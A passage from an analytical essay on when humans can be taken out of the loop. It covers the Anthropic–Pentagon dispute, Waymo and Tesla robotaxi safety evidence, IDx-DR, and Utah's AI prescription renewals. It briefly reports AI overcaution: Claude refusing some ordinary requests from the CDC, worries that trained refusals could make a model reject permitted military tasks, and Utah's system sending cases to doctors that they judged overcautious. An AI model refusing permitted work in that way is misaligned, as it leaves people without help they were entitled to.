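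The results also need to be compared with human performance. If soldiers with the same information and the same few seconds to decide hit the wrong target more often than the machine does, requiring a human decision causes avoidable deaths. An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its operator, so that the drone must either act autonomously or abandon the attack. These are good reasons to keep testing, and they fit Amodei's view that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary.

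### What a human role has to involve

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the period and the type of target. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. Some kinds are exempt from this review,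 including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.

The department's own policy therefore allows it to approve a weapon that Amodei rules out. It can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Anthropic could not count on existing rules to keep a person involved, which is why the "any lawful use" clause mattered so much to the company.

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is also unclear. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches, ready to abort, is autonomous under the directive, but Amodei's definition seems to exclude it because a human is still in the loop. Whether the human adds anything depends on details such as how long they have to decide. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired, and killed both men on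 board.

People did decide to fire, but they had little time and little information besides the machine's label. Human approval mostly determines who gets the blame unless the operator has some independent information about the target, enough time to use it, and the freedom to refuse without having to prove the machine wrong.

### Mass surveillance: a restriction that better models would not end

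Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance would apply even if Claude never made a mistake. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but argued that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values, and that any of it that is legal is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy detailed commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A model can combine these records, which reveal little individually, into a full picture of anyone's life.

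The government could always compile such a picture of one suspect, but labour costs kept it from doing so for everyone. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compile a profile from purchased records. Profiling 330 million people would take 165,000 analysts a full year, at 2,000 hours each. If a model can do it for ten cents per profile, the total is $33 million, a tiny part of a defence budget. The law on buying data has not changed, but labour costs no longer impose the limit that made it tolerable.

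A more accurate model makes this problem worse because it gives the government a more complete picture of each person. According to Lin's order, Anthropic also raised a reliability concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Fixing that would not resolve the main objection. A change in the law might, such as requiring agencies to get a warrant before they search purchased data and having outside auditors check that they comply. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

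There is no obvious point at which a large investigation becomes mass surveillance. Some people would consider a database query about 500 people near a bombing ordinary police work, while others would consider it a dragnet. A contract could address this by limiting how an agency chooses whom to search for, such as by requiring a specific suspicion about each person.

### Who should decide

The government's case can hold even if Anthropic is right about both uses. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who permits a bad use of AI, but not the managers of a software company. The armed forces already have to obey the Constitution, statutes and the laws of war, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions overrides choices that elected officials were entitled to make. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

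The government also argues that a supplier's restrictions are dangerous in themselves. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which describes the group's brief supporting the government, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A milder problem of this kind occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

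Michael added two complaints about Anthropic's conduct. He said the company had told the department in December 2025 that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, Anthropic put media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But if Michael is right that officials would have had to call for an exception, the department had a reason to worry, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer.

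Anthropic replied that it did not want to run operations. Its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The company had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

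These facts address the fear of a remote shutdown, but a refusal trained into the model could still make a weapon fail in battle if the model mistook a permitted task for a forbidden one. The appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's control over training. A restriction written only into a contract doesn't carry this risk, because the model doesn't enforce it. The sensible remedy would be to keep the two restrictions in the contract and have the department test each model for unwanted refusals, which it already had the chance to do.

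Anthropic's refusal to sell does not amount to a veto as long as the government can do what it has decided to do with other suppliers. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" without such concerns. This defense weakens as more companies adopt the same restrictions. If every frontier developer refused to support domestic surveillance, private companies would in effect have set national policy, however good their reasons. On weapons, a supplier's warning deserves weight because it knows a lot about how its product fails. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much privacy Americans should have, so its surveillance restriction is best seen as a stopgap until Congress decides.

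Even the strongest version of the government's case gives little support to a ban on unrelated business. It justifies choosing a different supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do. An analysis in Lawfare noted that the department could have ended the contract, declined to renew it or told contractors on particular projects not to use Claude. The government's own behaviour also undercuts its claim of danger. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Claude Mythos Preview in April.

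### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The clauses it published the next day allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because the department's Directive 3000.09 requires an "appropriate" level of human judgment, which can be met without a person approving each attack.

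OpenAI relied more on how it would supply its models. It would run them only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. Cloud-only access makes it hard to put a model inside a drone that has to work without a connection, though a model in the cloud could still help choose targets. Anthropic had no comparable way to see how the department used its models. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

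OpenAI ended up closer to Anthropic on surveillance. After criticism, it amended the agreement in early March to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data, an example Amodei had used. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that an agency describes as incidental.

The Information reported that Google signed a classified agreement in April allowing the government to use its AI for any lawful purpose. By that account, the agreement says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The restriction is therefore closer to a statement of intent than a limit Google can enforce.

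The three companies' restrictions use similar words but differ importantly in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the department changed its policy. OpenAI tied its weapons clause to the department's rules but kept some technical control. If the report is accurate, Google kept neither technical control nor prohibitions that would survive a policy change.

### The rules for everyone else

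Ordinary customers also accept limits on where and how they use AI models, usually without negotiating. The usage policy in a developer's terms lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 and OpenAI's of October 2025 both forbid developing weapons, interfering in elections and sexually exploiting children. Anthropic's commercial policy also forbids battlefield management. Michael complained on television in November about that ban and the one on weapons development. The department's own version of the policy was less strict even before the talks.

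Both companies permit some sensitive uses only if a person takes part. In law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing and education, Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions that directly affect people before they become final. Customers must also disclose that they use AI. These requirements apply to consumer products but not to services sold between businesses, presumably because a business is better able to check the output. OpenAI forbids giving tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, housing and policing without human review.

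The difference between Anthropic's two military restrictions also runs through these civilian rules.

| Use | Rule | Would a more reliable model remove the reason for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical or legal advice to the public | Allowed with a qualified professional | Largely |
| Decisions on jobs, housing or credit | Allowed with human review | Partly, since applicants may still want a person who can explain and correct the decision |
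| Tracking people by face without their consent | Forbidden | No |
| Developing biological weapons | Forbidden | No, and a better model would make the harm greater |

Anthropic's description of its policy mixes reasons based on the model's readiness with reasons based on people's rights. It covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", a phrase that suits medical advice much better than covert tracking. A developer should separate the two kinds of reason, because a rule based on readiness should specify a test the model can pass to have the rule lifted, while a rule based on rights should stay in force however well the model scores.

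Developers can enforce some of these rules much better than others. The misuse filters on the commercial version of Claude work best when the text reveals the purpose, as with a request for help making a pathogen more contagious. They do badly when the conversation doesn't reveal the purpose, since a request to match names with addresses looks the same whether it comes from a delivery company or from someone stalking a former partner.

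Human review is even harder to verify because it happens after the model has answered. A developer can see that a clinic's software asked for a treatment plan, but not whether a doctor read the plan or just clicked "approve". Unusually high volume is a clue that review may be inadequate. If one account produces 4,000 treatment plans in an eight-hour day and the clinic employs one reviewer, that person has about seven seconds for each plan. But the developer rarely knows how many reviewers a clinic has, so it would have to ask for staffing records or audit samples of approved work.

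The government version of Claude lacks even the first kind of detection. The system records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read them and the safeguard can't block anything. The two restrictions therefore depended on the department keeping its word, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. That is weak protection against secret misuse, but it has some value because agencies have lawyers, inspectors and employees who may report a breach. The department would also have had little reason to fight so hard to remove the clauses if it had expected to ignore them.

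## Robotaxis: deciding when to remove the safety driver

Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but it never said how reliable they would have to be. Robotaxi companies have to decide how reliable their cars must be before removing the safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published its criteria for approving driving without one and regularly publishes crash data. Tesla has also begun running robotaxis with no employee in the car to monitor them, but has published much less.

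### Who has to watch the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 3 the driver can look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver under certain conditions, and it must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

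A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer has approved it. When Waymo first offered driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix, the domain covered ordinary city streets but no motorways or parking lots, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Driving inside the domain provides little evidence about driving outside it. For example, a perfect record in Phoenix doesn't show that a car can stop on ice.

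### How many miles without a death

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

The 3/n bound for clean test records gives the answer if each mile counts as a trial. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a death in any one mile is about 3/n, and this must be no higher than the human rate of 0.0000000109:

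n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't use that approximation.

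The miles also count fully only for the software version that drove them. Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, engineers would have to leave one version unchanged for 16 months to collect enough miles, even if they knew of faults they could fix.

Developers therefore rely on events that happen more often. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, since a car could be very good at avoiding minor collisions and still fail to detect someone crossing an unlit road.

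Simulation can fill part of that gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how realistic the simulated sensors and road users are, so developers need other evidence too. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo combines its evidence in a safety case.

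### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo's standard for release is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some residual risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for judging whether a particular combination of vehicle, software and location meets this standard. The criteria fall roughly into four groups.

**Engineering.** Analysts list the ways the hardware, software or daily operations could cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimate the likelihood and worst plausible severity of each. They do the same for cyberattacks. Engineers also write requirements for the system, each with a measurable test, and analyse the risk from every requirement whose test the system has not passed.

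**Predicted crashes.** Waymo tests the car in conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light. It compares the car's performance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger, a tougher standard than the average driver. Waymo then predicts crash rates per million miles from real collisions and simulated versions of near misses, and compares them with a human benchmark. It separately reviews situations that could cause severe injuries and tracks how often staff are still discovering new ones.

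**Conduct in traffic.** The car has to meet targets for obeying traffic rules and for not blocking others by stopping or getting stranded. Waymo also assesses its behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists separately, so that a low overall crash rate can't hide a problem with these less protected road users.

**Finding and fixing faults.** Staff rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation gets a deadline and needs individual approval. After release, a field safety team watches for new problems and can suspend some or all of the service.

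The experts who run each method recommend targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them before the evaluation begins. Approving targets in advance makes it harder to lower them to meet a launch date. The board later decides whether to release the software and can limit the release, for example by excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually, or capping the miles the fleet may drive in each city. A mileage cap is useful when the predicted crash rate is uncertain. If the serious-crash rate is probably 0.02 per million miles but could be as high as 0.2, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.2 while Waymo learns the actual rate.

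Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. No criterion automatically outranks the others. The board uses its judgment to combine them, though a single event has blocked a release in the past. An outsider therefore knows which criteria Waymo uses but can't tell whether a given release passed easily or barely. The board and the staff who check the safety case all work for Waymo.

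### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

Outsiders can check what happens after release. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as certain, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own.

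| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, but even the smallest reduction in its interval is large. The results have been stable. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the period to March.

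Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the benchmark to compensate. That assumption favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

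The data can't yet settle the question about deaths. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and in January 2025 a person died when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a separate statistical test of fatal crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower for Waymo, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

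The researchers had to decide which incidents an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Robotaxi companies must report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 such reports qualified. Others might disagree with that judgment, but if the researchers had counted 50% more Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been about 53% below the human rate.

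The results for individual cities are less consistent. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. The two studies count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts for how much of its driving is in the busiest districts, which probably explains some of the gap.

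Critics say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because it compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones (reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). Insurance data largely counter this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles and included a benchmark of recent human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, almost the same as its advantage over all cars.

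The objection that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers is harder to answer. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi with a sober driver would want to know how the two compare, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to work that out.

Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash reports. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. No child had been hurt, so the fault did not appear in the injury statistics. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such unusual cases, according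 to Infobae.

The evidence is nevertheless strong that Waymo's cars cause less injury than the drivers they replace on city streets in these five areas. It doesn't automatically extend to freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, or to snow. Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 cities by autumn 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The company is therefore already relying on its release process in places where it has little crash data.

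### Cruise: a permission withdrawn after one crash

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, had a good average safety record, but that did not protect it from the consequences of one crash. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

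On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise found later that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

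One crash is almost no evidence of a crash rate, but it can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares. If a human driver drags someone after a collision, we learn little about other drivers, but all 950 Cruise cars could have made the same mistake the next day. The department also depended on Cruise for information about its cars, so doubts about the company's honesty weakened the rest of Cruise's evidence. The department set no end date for the suspension and required Cruise to convince it that the cars were safe.

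### Is a car with remote helpers unsupervised?

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars from a distance. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Whether this counts as supervision depends on what the helper can do and how quickly.

A Waymo car contacts a human agent when it needs more information about an unusual situation, such as whether a lane is closed. The software keeps driving, and the agent isn't expected to brake if a child runs into the road. The driving is unsupervised by the definition used here, although a person contributes to some decisions. An operator who continuously watches the road through the cameras and can brake in time is supervising the car, even from another city. For this reason, Waymo's definition of fully autonomous operation rules out a remote driver as well as one in the seat.

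This kind of help works only if the software detects that it needs help. Cruise's car did not detect that a person was underneath it. The helpers can also receive more requests than they can handle. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time. The resulting backlog left cars standing in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. A release decision should therefore cover how many helpers are on duty and what the cars do when nobody answers.

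### Why a watching driver can be a poor backup

People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, so keeping a person behind the wheel may be less cautious than it seems. In 2013, Google tested a motorway self-driving system on its own employees and found some of them using their phones or asleep. It gave up on handing control back to a driver and concentrated on cars that don't need one.

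Trained safety drivers can stop paying attention too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency.

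NHTSA found a similar pattern among ordinary drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, so an attentive driver would often have had time to brake.

Improving the software can make the car and driver together less safe. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the driver, who sees these mistakes regularly, stays alert and catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. Now suppose an update reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver comes to trust the car and catches only 80% of them. One now gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

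The dangerous stage is when the car is good enough to lull safety drivers into inattention but not good enough to drive alone. The developer can keep drivers attentive, with cameras that check where they are looking and shifts short enough for them to stay alert, or it can improve the software until the car no longer needs them.

### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised cars

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. It can handle most of a trip, but the owner must watch the road, be ready to take over at any moment, and accept responsibility for the driving. In December 2025 a California judge found that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers about this. Two months earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes.

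Tesla said in November 2025 that cars using Full Self-Driving went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Even if this comparison is fair, the Tesla figure measures the software and an attentive owner together. If owners prevent nine out of ten crashes, the software alone would have a major collision every 500,000 miles, which is worse than the average driver. To justify removing the driver, Tesla would have to show how often owners intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

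Tesla removed the human supervisor from its robotaxis in stages. When the Austin service began in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to step in. Tesla tested cars without an employee in December, and in January 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in a small number of them, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Observers saw other Teslas following these cars, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed why. If people in the following cars could stop the robotaxis, Tesla was still supervising the rides from another vehicle.

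Tesla's unsupervised fleet stayed small for months. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited a crowdsourced tracker that suggested only about four such cars were active in Austin, out of 37 Tesla robotaxis. Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that, by August, none of the 170 recently tracked rides there had a monitor in the car. Bonk adds that remote drivers had been involved in some earlier rides billed as unsupervised. On 3 September Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

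Moving in small steps is sensible, and Waymo also introduces new software gradually. But Tesla has published nothing comparable to Waymo's criteria for when to take the next step, and one million miles is too few to judge safety from crash results. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about three injury crashes in that distance, so even if Tesla had none, the difference would only just be statistically significant. Serious injuries are much rarer, so Tesla would need about 18 million miles without one to reach the same significance.

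A mileage total also doesn't give a crash rate. Jalopnik mentioned an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis, most of which still had monitors, were crashing four times as often as human drivers. The true ratio could be much lower, because companies must report scrapes that people usually don't. Outsiders had trouble checking the estimate because Tesla withheld descriptions of its robotaxi crashes from the public federal data in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage data, but a company with a normal mix of crashes could still have far too many.

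Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current reporting system is not good enough for monitoring robotaxis as they expand, according to Infobae. A rule requiring every operator to report each crash and its driverless miles by city would let regulators check Tesla's decision to remove its safety monitors against the resulting crash rate.

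## Prescriptions and diagnoses issued without a doctor's review

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, software that screens people with diabetes for an eye disease. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the images. The developer fixed the test for IDx-DR in advance, whereas Tesla removed the monitors from its robotaxis without publishing a test that the cars had to pass first. In 2026 Utah began a trial that could take doctors out of prescription renewals, a riskier decision than eye screening.

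### IDx-DR: one disease and two answers

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness and often has no symptoms until a late stage. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software gives one of two results. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the patient does not and should repeat the test in 12 months.

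Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded IDx, and his colleagues tested the software at ten primary care clinics on 900 people with diabetes but no known history of diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff photographed their eyes after four hours of training. A specialist centre in Wisconsin independently graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and 819 people had usable results from both the software and the centre.

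To meet the trial's two preset targets, the software had to flag more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity).

| Software's result | Had the disease | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Repeat in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 173/198, or 87.4%, and specificity was 556/621, or 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% adjust for recruiting extra people likely to have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded their targets, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be a little below the 85% target.

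IDx's software missed about one in eight people who had the disease. Without a target set beforehand, IDx and its critics would have had no agreed standard for judging whether that was good enough.

The limited consequences of an error also made autonomy easier to defend. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who corrects it. There is usually another chance to catch a missed case a year later, and the FDA excluded people for whom a year might be too long to wait, such as pregnant women and anyone with blurred vision. The agency noted that about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. For them, the alternative to an imperfect test was often no test. But a wrong all-clear could still harm someone who would otherwise have gone to a specialist.

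The FDA has since cleared other autonomous tests for the same disease, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024 it cleared a version of AEYE-DS that works with a handheld camera. In Europe, ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report on chest X-rays by itself, but only when it finds nothing abnormal, and radiologists report on the rest.

### How Utah's programme works

Patients flagged by IDx-DR go on to see a doctor, but an AI system that renews prescriptions lets patients get a drug without that step. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), published by the Utah Department of Commerce in January 2026, describes what it calls the first state-approved programme to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health company based in New York. A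 2024 state law allows Utah's AI office to suspend particular rules while a company tests a product.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for Doctronic's prescription renewal system, which officials and the company signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about the drug's effectiveness, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If everything fits the medical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

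The list has 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes injected drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids. The state says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it is unclear which drugs this covers. In May the same office proposed requiring a recent blood test before the system renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

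A case goes to a doctor if the records conflict, the patient's condition is complicated or the answers suggest a problem with the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor too.

### Three stages of review

The agreement withdraws the doctors gradually:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
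2. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts described a stricter rule than the signed agreement, which sets the first batch at 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gave the first batch as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so that would have meant 2,250 reviews.

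If the doctors found no errors in 250 independent cases, the 3/n bound would put the error rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Reviewing so few cases is also unlikely to catch rare disasters. A fatal mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals has about a 2.5% chance of appearing among 250 cases, and about a 12% chance among the 1,250 in the first two stages combined.

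The total also doesn't show how little evidence there is about the more dangerous drugs. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, and errors with them can cause serious bleeding. If patients requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 cases would involve one of those five. Seven cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 35%. Requiring 250 cases for each class of drug would have avoided this problem.

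Early users who choose a chatbot may also be better at describing their health than later users, such as a confused patient with nine prescriptions. A good record with early users is therefore weak evidence about later ones, just as a robotaxi's good record in the conditions it was designed for is weak evidence about how it will drive in others.

In the second stage, a doctor may discover a mistake after the patient has taken the drug. That is tolerable for an unnecessary allergy pill, but with a blood thinner it could be too late to prevent harm.

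The biggest difference from IDx-DR is that the agreement lists measures, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no thresholds for moving to the next stage. The state told doctors that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" first, which leaves the judgment to officials.

### What the reviewing doctors found

Utah published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of them.

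That is about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests that the system would have issued and the first doctor would not yet have. A second doctor then reviewed each disputed case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended one, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither found appropriate. Those renewals would not necessarily have hurt anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

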